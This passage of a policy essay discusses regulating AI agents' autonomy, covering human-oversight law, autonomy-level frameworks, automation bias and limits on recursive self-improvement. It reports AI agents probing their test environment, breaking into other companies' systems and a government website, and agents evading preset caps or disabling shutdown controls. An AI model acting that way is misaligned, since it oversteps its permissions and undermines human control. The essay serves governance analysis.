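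Aguirre treats self-improvement separately from the three defining properties. Aguirre predicts that once AI matches human researchers at AI research, runaway self-improvement will probably make it much more capable, and suggests that this process may already have begun. That prediction makes the case for limits more urgent, but strict liability could be justified without it, because a general, capable and autonomous agent could cause great harm even if its successor were no better.

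Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to put into such a law. If a user can switch an agent from asking permission to acting without it, its developer could claim protection for a low-autonomy product that most customers run at high autonomy. If lawmakers instead counted any autonomy that a user could easily switch on, almost every capable general model would count as highly autonomous, and the rule would in practice depend only on the other two properties.

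*Engineering the future* tries to solve this with guarantees about what an autonomous system can do. Each guarantee would give the probability of an event and a reason to believe that figure, as engineers do for other safety-critical machines. In some cases, a mathematical proof might show that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and the chapter suggests that AI might help them do the same for much more complex ones. Without such evidence, a regulator applying Aguirre's rule would have to trust a developer's settings or treat every capable general model as autonomous.

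## Rules that act on autonomy and how well they work

In lending, driving, warfare and share trading, lawmakers limited what machines may do without a person, even though they had not settled how capable those machines would become. Their rules leave different stages of the decision-and-action loop to people, so they prevent different kinds of harm.

### Lending, driving, weapons and trading

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) limits automation at the choosing stage. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank can still let a program refuse loans by itself if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the customer has explicitly agreed. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, the customer can demand that a person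 step in and can contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves room for rubber-stamping, since a clerk who clicks "confirm" on every refusal has technically taken part in the decision. The British version of the rule addresses this by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" (*Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

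The EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in 2023. A credit agency had calculated how likely a person was to repay, and a lender had made the decision. The court held that the agency's calculation was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A lender who simply follows the score has little left to decide, so the right now covers interpreting information as well as choosing what to do.

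Article 22 still applies as adopted, although the European Commission has proposed changing it. EDRi, a campaign group, welcomed an early compromise text in which member states dropped that change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the wider package, but the European Parliament has not.

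Driving rules treat controlling the car and watching the road as separate tasks. With ordinary driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. In a more automated car, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. United Nations rules on automated lane keeping normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself. That is long enough for someone reading email but not for someone asleep, so the car must also monitor whether the driver is available. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, while an authorised car is driving itself, the company behind the system is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted if it speeds.

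In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of War summarises its main requirement as a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This concerns the choosing stage, but it does not require anyone to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and when a weapon may fire on its own. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would cover an armed drone but not a far more autonomous agent that shut down a hospital's network.

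The wording is flexible enough that the armed forces could change people's role without changing the rule. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then be on the loop instead of in it. One reason given in the doctrine is the speed of future warfare. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

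In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The Senate's defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not describe what that judgment would look like. A more basic problem, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, is that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

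Trading rules limit autonomy at the point where software acts. The American rule that the SEC enforced against Knight Capital allows a broker to let software choose every trade, but the broker must have controls that stop any order that breaks a preset limit or looks like a mistake from reaching the exchange. European rules also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which cancels all their unfilled orders at once.

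### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a more general rule for "high-risk" systems, a category based mostly on what a system is used for, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit. Its *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures suited to the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it in a safe state. The article therefore concentrates on people's ability to interpret and check a system, and mostly leaves companies free to let it choose and act.

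As an exception, when a system identifies someone by their face or other physical features, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Lawmakers had set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses, but an amending law postponed it in July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas considers the new schedule the most important practical change in that law (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

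| Rule | Stage it mainly constrains | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Choosing | A part in significant decisions about someone, or a review afterwards |
| Driving rules | Observing and acting | Watching the road, or taking over on request |
| Directive 3000.09 | Choosing | Judgment over the use of force |
| American market-access rule | Acting | Limits that block an order |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Interpreting and checking | The ability to understand, overrule and stop the system |

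A bank or a broker can comply with these rules, and a regulator can enforce them, whether or not AI research is about to accelerate. The older rules also cover very simple software. The main weakness of these rules is that most apply to one known kind of action, such as refusing a loan or placing an order, while a general-purpose agent might do both and also take actions that no lawmaker has listed.

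### Controls that follow the agent

In January 2026, Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for agentic AI that covers agents in general rather than their use in a particular industry. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deploying it, and to define when a person must approve an action, especially an irreversible one. It also advises them to test and monitor agents, and to tell users what the agents can do and what users remain responsible for.

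To follow this advice in the overnight arrangement, the software company could let its model install repairs by itself, since the engineers can restore the old code, but require approval before the model deletes customer records. The company would also keep a log of the model's actions and an off-switch.

A log doesn't prevent harm as it happens, and it helps later only if somebody reads and understands it. An off-switch works immediately but can itself cause damage. For example, if an engineer stops a model after it has deleted an old table of customer addresses but before it has copied in the new one, the company is left with no addresses. This is why Article 14 calls for a halt in a safe state, and why Feng and colleagues list the design of the switch among the questions developers still have to answer.

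An agent that deals with other organisations also needs a way to identify itself. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* lists identification and authentication among the things governance has to provide. A supplier that receives an order from an agent could then check which company sent it and whether the agent had authority to buy. Identification would also help between agents. If the software in the Hugging Face incident had accepted approvals only with a digital signature from a named employee, one agent's approval would not have authorised another to act.

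Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would let outsiders see how much an agent is designed to do alone. The developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body might be a government institute, a non-profit such as METR or a private company. It would run its own tests in private, then issue the certificate or ask the developer to improve the agent or the case. Other developers and their agents could read the certificate before deciding whether to work with the agent. This could help them avoid, for example, a team made up entirely of level 1 agents, which would get nothing done because each would be waiting for instructions.

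A certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so any change to these can invalidate it. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor updates. Even so, a developer that changed its agent every week would need about 50 reviews a year, and a change that looked minor could matter a great deal. For example, a new password might let an agent install code that it could previously only suggest. Certificates would be easier to maintain for agents that rarely change, such as one that a hospital buys and keeps for years, than for a coding agent whose users can add tools and turn off approval requirements.

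### How ExxonMobil sets the level

Zheng and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding how much autonomy an agent should have. Reviewers rate the system's capability from C1 to C5, and the rating sets the highest level of autonomy they may allow, from A1 to A5.

| Capability | Comparable role | Highest level allowed | What people do at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: gives a result when called | Tool | A1, "hands on" | Run each task themselves, calling on the agent |
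| C2: reasons well enough to advise | Assistant | A2, "instructions on" | Decide and act on the agent's advice |
| C3: plans and completes a defined task | Junior operator | A3, "eyes on" | Supervise while the agent acts |
| C4: plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Senior operator | A4, "mind on" | Set goals and limits, and handle exceptions |
| C5: runs and adapts a whole operation | Plant manager | A5, "mind off" | Set policies in advance |

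The reviewers then ask whether the risk at the highest available level is acceptable. They consider how much harm the agent could do, whether people could undo it and who would be accountable for it. If the risk is too high, they assess a lower level. If even A1 is too risky, the team has to redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to end up between A1 and A3.

One of the company's systems repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When an employee asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent divides the work among specialist agents. One finds the gap, another reads the logs to work out the cause, and another starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialist rates only C3, but together they can pursue a goal through several steps, so the whole system rates C4. Someone who reviewed only the individual agents would have missed the higher rating.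 The system does not reach C5 because it does not continuously monitor itself and adapt.

The rating made A4 available, which would have let the system run repair jobs without supervision. The company chose A3 because a bad job could corrupt data that depended on the repaired data, or lower its quality without anybody noticing. A supervisor therefore approves consequential actions and can reverse them. A3 was safe enough partly because people can compare the results with correct data, the repairs are reversible, and each specialist reasons through only three or four steps at a time. The software also carries the employee's identity through to every tool, limits how often an agent can repeat a loop, and keeps records that nobody can alter. The company could instead have chosen A2, where the system recommends repairs and people carry them out. It can move between A2 and A3 without re-rating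 the system's capability.

A second system answers questions from engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas wells. It rates C3, but the company allows it only A2. People have no outside record to check its conclusions against, and they cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

Zheng and colleagues make permission a separate decision with stated reasons, which a capability score cannot provide. But an agent can qualify for A3 if a person approves its actions, if people can reverse them, or if the company has some other way of limiting the damage. Two agents at A3 could therefore differ as much as the approval arrangement and the overnight one. Reversing a mistake also depends on somebody noticing it. The company could undo a bad repair job, but if the damage isn't obvious, analysts may use the wrong figures for weeks first.

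The cap also fits poorly with simple automation. A thermostat would rate no higher than C1, and at A1 it could not start the heating until someone called on it. Zheng and colleagues accept elsewhere that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, and a reviewer would need that exception often. Zheng and colleagues' two systems are worked examples, with no report of how many errors occurred at each level, so they show that a company can use the procedure but not that it prevents accidents.

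### Whether people catch the mistakes

Most of these rules assume that a person who can overrule a machine will do so when it is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green also argued that these policies can make things worse, because an agency can use the presence of a human to justify a faulty algorithm and then blame that person when the algorithm fails.

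One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. This suggests that a hospital can't rely on radiologists to correct its software, although real software would presumably be wrong less often than the suggestions in the experiment.

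A more accurate system can be harder to supervise, because people who trust automation are less likely to notice when it fails. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 repairs by the software company's model are bad. An engineer who reads all 1,000 catches 16, and four reach customers. A better model then makes only two bad repairs in 1,000. After weeks without finding anything wrong, the engineer reads less closely and catches only one. Customers now get one bad repair instead of four. But at ten minutes per repair, the engineer spends 167 hours to catch a single bad one, and the company may reasonably wonder whether tests or a second model would be a better use of the money.

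Article 14 requires developers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this emphasis on developers does not properly address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning will do little for a clerk who has 30 seconds per case and whose manager asks for an explanation only when the clerk disagrees with the machine. The employer controls both conditions. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who thinks too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is watching it.

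Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one was appropriate and present evidence that its form of oversight worked, and the public could review both. The same test would suit AI agents. A company that relied on an engineer's approval could plant a few bad repairs each month and count how many the engineer caught. This would cost little, and a regulator would learn more from the result than from a policy of keeping a human in the loop.

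### Being able to step in

Anthropic argues from its data on Claude Code use that requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. It says rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when they need to. Experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often, which is consistent with this view. The approach in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is similar for most high-risk systems.

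Intervention only works if it comes soon enough:

time to notice + time to stop < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose the model installs a faulty repair at 2 a.m. and the company sends its bills at 9 a.m. An automatic check compares the totals every hour, and an engineer on call needs 30 minutes to restore the old code. Even in the worst case the fault is gone by 3.30 a.m., so nobody needs to approve the repair beforehand. If the model instead sends a payment that becomes final in ten seconds, the check and the engineer would act too late. The company needs to approve such payments first or cap their size.

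Intervention can fail on any one term in the inequality. Knight's staff noticed the unwanted shares soon after the market opened but took 45 minutes to stop the router. OpenAI's agents spent weeks probing their test environment before the people responsible understood what this meant. The case for intervention is therefore much stronger where a company has measured these times than where it only has a stop button. The company also has to measure them again when it gets a faster model, which can do more damage before anyone notices.

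Requiring approval in advance is still the better choice for actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo. An engineer can think about each decision when there are three a day, but not when there are three hundred.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would go further and rule out the most autonomous agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should not be Developed*, argue that the more control people give up to a system, the more risk they face. They grade agents by how much of a program's course the model determines. At the lowest level, the model only processes text. At successively higher levels, it chooses between paths a developer has written, chooses tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code outside any constraints people set in advance.

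Mitchell and colleagues considered how more autonomy would affect 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency. Some effects are mixed. An agent with more freedom can help a user with more tasks, but is also more likely to take over somebody's job. For safety, security and privacy, they find that more autonomy only increases the risk. Up to the fourth level, developers control what code the agent can use and can block actions such as messaging strangers. An agent that writes its own code might create a vulnerability that nobody had foreseen. Steps that each look safe could also combine into something harmful.

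Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. The example supports keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions that leave at least a few minutes to think. It is less relevant to an agent that fixes invoices, because most of its mistakes cost money and the company can correct them.

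Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on product descriptions, earlier research and news reports. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so their ranking of risks is a reasoned judgment, though the incidents of 2026 have made it more persuasive. Their definition of full autonomy is harder to apply. Even in the approval arrangement, the software company's model writes code and runs it on an isolated computer to test a repair. If that computer counts as a constraint set in advance, the agent is not fully autonomous. If it doesn't, a ban on fully autonomous agents would cover most of the coding agents already on sale, including those whose users approve every change.

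Human involvement also makes the results of some tasks worse. Automatic emergency braking is useful because it does not wait for the driver. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and better than the person alone when the person was better. The experiments predate today's models, which are better than people at more tasks, so the losses may now be more common.

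Emergency braking is consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' argument, because a braking system follows code that engineers wrote and tested. The disagreement is about open-ended agents that outperform their supervisors. Comparing average accuracy cannot settle it, because a supervisor who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse might still prevent a disaster.

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 refunds a year. Without a reviewer, it makes 1,000 small errors that cost £20 each, and about once a year it pays out £100,000 by mistake. A reviewer overrules some good decisions, which raises the number of small errors to 1,500, but catches the large error half the time.

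| Arrangement | Small errors | Large error, on average | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | £20,000 | £100,000 | £120,000 |
| Agent with a reviewer | £30,000 | £50,000 | £80,000 |
| Agent alone, with refunds over £500 going to a person | £20,000 | Almost nothing | About £20,000 |

The reviewer is worth having, at least before counting the reviewer's salary, even though the agent makes better decisions alone. A cap on refunds is better still, because it requires human attention only where a mistake would be expensive. But the cap protects the company only as long as the agent cannot get around it, and an agent that can write and run its own code is the most likely to do so. Mitchell and colleagues therefore call for new methods to verify that an agent stays within its limits and cannot override them.

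## Whether autonomy can be governed with the explosion question open

A simple argument supports making rules on autonomy now, before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Systems that act without a person can do harm at any rate of progress, and people can observe and limit how much a system does alone. If both premises are true, the rules are worth having whether or not an explosion is possible. For example, a cap on the refunds an AI system can issue protects a company in the same way whether AI research is about to speed up a hundredfold or stall, and so does an off-switch.

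### Harm at any rate of progress

The program that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012 never improved. The models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were far more capable, but they were not improving themselves either. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, the cloud-computing firm Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a later case, from 28 September, in which AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. The research group Transluce thought the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. The same day, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had safety concerns.

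NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the Hugging Face incident did little tangible harm. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he warned in September that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving in the same way could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast depends on models continuing to improve, but not on each gain speeding up the next, so someone who thinks an explosion is impossible could still accept it.

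The second premise needs a qualification, because a company can set what an agent is permitted to do but has to test whether the agent keeps to that. Observation is at least becoming easier, even inside AI research. In September Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes a complex task from start to finish on a simple instruction while people supervise. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* reports that the share was about 26%, up from zero in February, and that no task ran without any human involvement. The figure is rough, because a version of Claude did the grading, using an outside firm's scoring system, and people then checked the results. But it measures exercised autonomy directly, and Anthropic says any leading developer could publish the same kind of figure.

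### Policy for people who disagree about the odds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position for different reasons. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea for policy, and would rather ask how much power people give AI systems than how intelligent the systems are. They also expect much of people's future work to consist of controlling AI.

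Narayanan and Kapoor also recognise that many experts disagree with them and that policymakers cannot wait for the disagreement to be resolved. They do not think policymakers can resolve it by estimating the probability of a catastrophe, since nobody has a sound basis for such a number. They instead recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage from unpredicted failures and help society recover, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better cyber defences. These measures would be useful whether progress is slow or fast. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because society would then depend on those few never making a serious mistake.

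The software company's ability to undo a bad overnight repair is a small example of resilience, and it is useful whichever theory of AI progress is correct.

But resilience depends partly on the pace of progress, because recovery takes time. Suppose a hospital needs six months to fix each new kind of weakness in its computers. If attackers' tools improve once a year, the hospital is protected half the time, but if they improve every month, it never catches up. Resilience therefore works worst when progress is very fast, which is the scenario Narayanan and Kapoor consider least likely, and people who expect an explosion have reason to want more than resilience.

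In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) warns that premature rules could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, but that moving too slowly could mean tolerating high risk. He suggests developing risk management the way companies develop products, by adopting rough versions early and revising them often. This approach suits limits on autonomy, which a company can change quickly, much better than it suits criminal law.

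### Internal use and misuse

Many rules on autonomy apply to products, but the work that could lead to an intelligence explosion happens inside companies. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Elon Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from mistakes it might make as a product, but doesn't stop it from working on its successor inside the company.

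Lawmakers can avoid this gap by regulating actions instead of releases. For example, a rule that a person must approve any change to live customer data applies equally to an agent that a company bought and one that it built. Amodei's proposals have moved in this direction. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to block the deployment of dangerous models. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that by late November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block internal training and deployment too. Developers would also have to give outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to their safety practices.

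Enforcement depends on that access. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies have already failed to provide it fully, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect. METR's experience at Anthropic supports this, since the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Mowshowitz also worries that a company could write one risk report to satisfy the law and keep its real analysis elsewhere. Rules for internal use are possible, but regulators will find them harder to check than rules for products.

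A second gap is misuse. Limits on autonomy would not stop the poisoner with the toxicity program, and they can do little about models that people download and modify at home. Governments need other rules for these cases, such as restrictions on access like those OpenAI placed on Astra's hacking abilities. Rules on autonomy can still help against the harms they do cover.

### How the odds affect what a rule is worth

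An objection about the burden of regulation is harder to answer. A rule that imposes little burden may be worthwhile whatever the odds of an explosion, but a very burdensome one may be worthwhile only if an explosion is fairly likely.

Suppose a government is considering two rules. One requires companies to log their agents' actions, limit the agents' permissions and keep a working off-switch. The other requires developers to wait 75 days (an invented figure) before using a new frontier model to build its successor.

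| | Limits on agents | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | £2 billion | £20 billion |
| Ordinary harm prevented per year | £3 billion | £4 billion |
| Further harm prevented if an explosion begins that year | None | £1,000 billion |
| Net benefit if the chance of an explosion is 0.1% | £1 billion | −£15 billion |
| Net benefit if the chance is 1% | £1 billion | −£6 billion |
| Net benefit if the chance is 5% | £1 billion | £34 billion |

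If p is the chance that an explosion begins in a given year, the net benefit of the wait, in billions of pounds, is

4 + 1,000p − 20

which is positive when p is above 1.6%. The limits on agents pay for themselves at any value of p, so a government could adopt them without an opinion on the question. It could not decide on the wait without one.

The answer also depends on how much harm the wait would prevent in an explosion. If it were only £100 billion, p would have to exceed 16%. Two officials who agreed on p could still disagree about the rule if one thought the extra time would achieve little.

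Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can say what p is. That is a good reason to distrust precise calculations, but a government that rejects the wait is also guessing, in this example that p is below 1.6%. Policymakers can avoid guessing only by choosing rules that their ordinary benefits are enough to justify.

This applies to rules on autonomy as well as to waiting, since some of those rules, such as a duty to approve every repair, are expensive. While the explosion question is open, the case for regulating autonomy is strongest for cheap measures and for rules on dangerous actions that happen rarely.

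### Rules that may come too late

People who expect an explosion have another objection to waiting for evidence. Suppose that a company's first round of self-improvement takes six months, the second three months, the third a month and a half, and so on. All the rounds would finish within 12 months:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... = 12 months

A legislature that noticed the pattern at the end of the second round, nine months in, would have three months left before the process ended. If it took 18 months to pass a law, the law would come 15 months too late. A real process would reach some limit before completing infinitely many rounds, but the law would still be late.

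Legislating early has its own drawbacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei refers to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He explains that Anthropic backed only transparency laws in 2025 because stricter ones might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. In June 2026 he thought it was time for mandatory testing, including tests for automated research that could accelerate other dangers, but he still advised against getting ahead of the evidence with more aggressive measures. Less than six months later, before lawmakers following that advice would have finished a bill, he proposed a legal limit on the speed of self-improvement.

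A government can partly escape the dilemma by preparing powers it does not yet use. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that employees of AI companies published in July, takes this approach. The programmer Simon Willison counts 1,324 signatures and quotes its request for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the tools to exist in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, defends preparing early, arguing that cooperation between companies and governments takes groundwork that nobody can lay at the last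 minute.

In the example above, an agency that already had the power to order a delay, and needed 30 days to use it, could act in the tenth month, during the third round. It would also need to know that the rounds were getting shorter, which it could learn if governments required developers to report their generation times, as Toby Ord suggests. If a developer reported rounds of 180, 150, 110 and 70 days, an official would know that something had changed, though four numbers cannot show where the trend will end. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* also recommends that laboratories track the pace of software progress as an early warning. It concludes that none of the known bottlenecks is certain to prevent a period of dramatically faster progress.

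Reporting takes little effort, and it would be useful to sceptics too, because steady generation times would support their view. But officials may not use a power they have been given in law, because they would have to slow down their own country's leading companies based on a few data points, probably while those companies disputed the figures.

### Human sign-off in AI research

AI research is a decision-and-action loop. Researchers observe how the last model performed, interpret its failures, choose a change, train a new model and check the result. A law requiring a person to approve each new model before it began work on its successor would put that person in the loop in the ordinary sense. The law would regulate autonomy and also slow recursive self-improvement (RSI).

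The idea predates the incidents of 2026. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses the principle that AI may work on improving AI, including itself, only if people have expressly agreed to the work and take part in it. It notes that nobody has worked out what makes such approval meaningful. Two of the four safeguards it recommends are that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even after automating the work, and that they can detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power.

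Requiring human approval for every step would be impractical. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering, according to Reporter.gr. If each asked for approval ten times a day and each request took ten minutes to read, the company would need 6,250 people reading requests eight hours a day. A rule would have to be limited to a few important decisions. Starting work on a new generation of AI is a natural choice because it happens rarely and affects everything that follows.

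Suppose the law sets a minimum of 75 days for each round, so that people have time to test the new model before they decide. In the example with rounds of six months, three months and so on, the first two rounds already take longer than that, so the rule doesn't affect them. From the third round on, each takes 75 days instead of 45, then 23, then 11. The company completes eight rounds in two years, whereas without the rule it would have completed all eight within one year. Under the rule, no schedule could fit more than nine rounds into two years.

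The length of the minimum matters a great deal, and so does the size of each gain.

| Minimum time per round | Most rounds possible in two years | Total gain if each round doubles capability | Total gain if each round adds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 52 | About 4.5 quadrillion-fold | 142-fold |
| 60 days | 12 | 4,096-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 75 days | 9 | 512-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 90 days | 8 | 256-fold | 2.1-fold |

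Any fixed minimum rules out growth that becomes infinite in finite time, for the reason Ord gives, but growth could still be dangerously fast. A model 512 times as capable as the one people learned to supervise two years earlier could be well beyond their control, even if they approved each of the nine steps and followed every rule.

The minimum wait also applies only to the cycles the law covers, which may not include a model's improvements to its own tools. The company's previous model could continue doing research during the wait.

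A company might also avoid the rule by taking smaller steps. If the law applied only to models at least 20% more capable than their predecessor, the company could finish a model 19% more capable than the last every month and never have to wait. After two years, its models would be about 65 times as capable as at the start. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that people had approved, rather than the last one the company had trained.

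### Proposals to limit self-improvement

The closest proposal to this example is in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), which lists speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement" as one of five principles for legislation. By "full", he means without human involvement. Developers would have to wait before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a competent agency could extend it considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*.

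Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Amodei argues that even this stops a new model from immediately starting on the next generation, and says the company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Pre-training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so a 14-day wait makes only a modest difference now. It would matter more if rounds became very short, but it would then allow far more of them than the 60- to 90-day wait he wants the law to require, as the table shows.

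A waiting period doesn't require anyone's approval, so once the 60 days are over, the model may start work even if nobody has learned anything about it. The wait limits how soon a company may use a capability for one purpose, but it limits autonomy only if a person must then decide whether the model may start. Amodei's other principles, which include mandatory testing and a government power to block internal use, would add such decisions.

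The time is useful only if people do something with it. Amodei makes this point and names operations, alignment, understanding models' internal workings and testing as the priorities. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it does suggest that a company can do useful work during a delay. People can want those issues fixed whether or not they believe in an intelligence explosion.

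Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, announced a stricter plan in September. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban recursive self-improvement by AI models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves it, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Auditors inside each frontier laboratory would report to the agency, and employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties.

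The two bans need different justifications. An agent that disables its own off-switch is a problem at any level of capability, so banning this requires no view about the growth of AI. Banning self-improvement makes sense only if it is unusually dangerous. It is also unclear how much this second ban covers. Common Dreams describes the target as AI that improves itself and modifies its objectives "without human input", which would leave the software company's successor arrangement legal. Stan's description does not clearly include that condition. Both accounts rely on CNBC's report of a summary, so the final text may settle the question.

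Casar's call to "Ban RSI" appears broader still. According to Reason, he has called a ban on RSI, which is narrower than his superintelligence bill, a priority for the next Congress. Its effect would depend on how it defined RSI. A ban on AI that builds better AI without people would affect no company today, since none has reached that point, but a ban on any use of AI to build better AI would stop much of the current work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

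The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from advanced technology, supports a temporary limit on RSI. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the institute's response to the statement by heads of government, urges countries to press companies to limit the use of RSI immediately, until researchers have made it safe. It also calls for investment in hardware that could verify compliance with an international agreement including China and the United States. Verification would be useful for many kinds of agreement. But the immediate limit has no fixed end date, so its drawbacks depend on how long the research takes, and anyone who thinks an explosion very unlikely would probably not accept it.

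OpenAI's leaders would restrict capability more directly. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people on the same day as Amodei's essay. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. The limits would apply whether a system reached a threshold through 20 years of human research or in a month.

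| Proposal | What it would do | View of an explosion it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting generation times | Show officials whether rounds are getting shorter | None |
| Khanna's ban on changing shutdown controls | Limit one kind of autonomous action | None |
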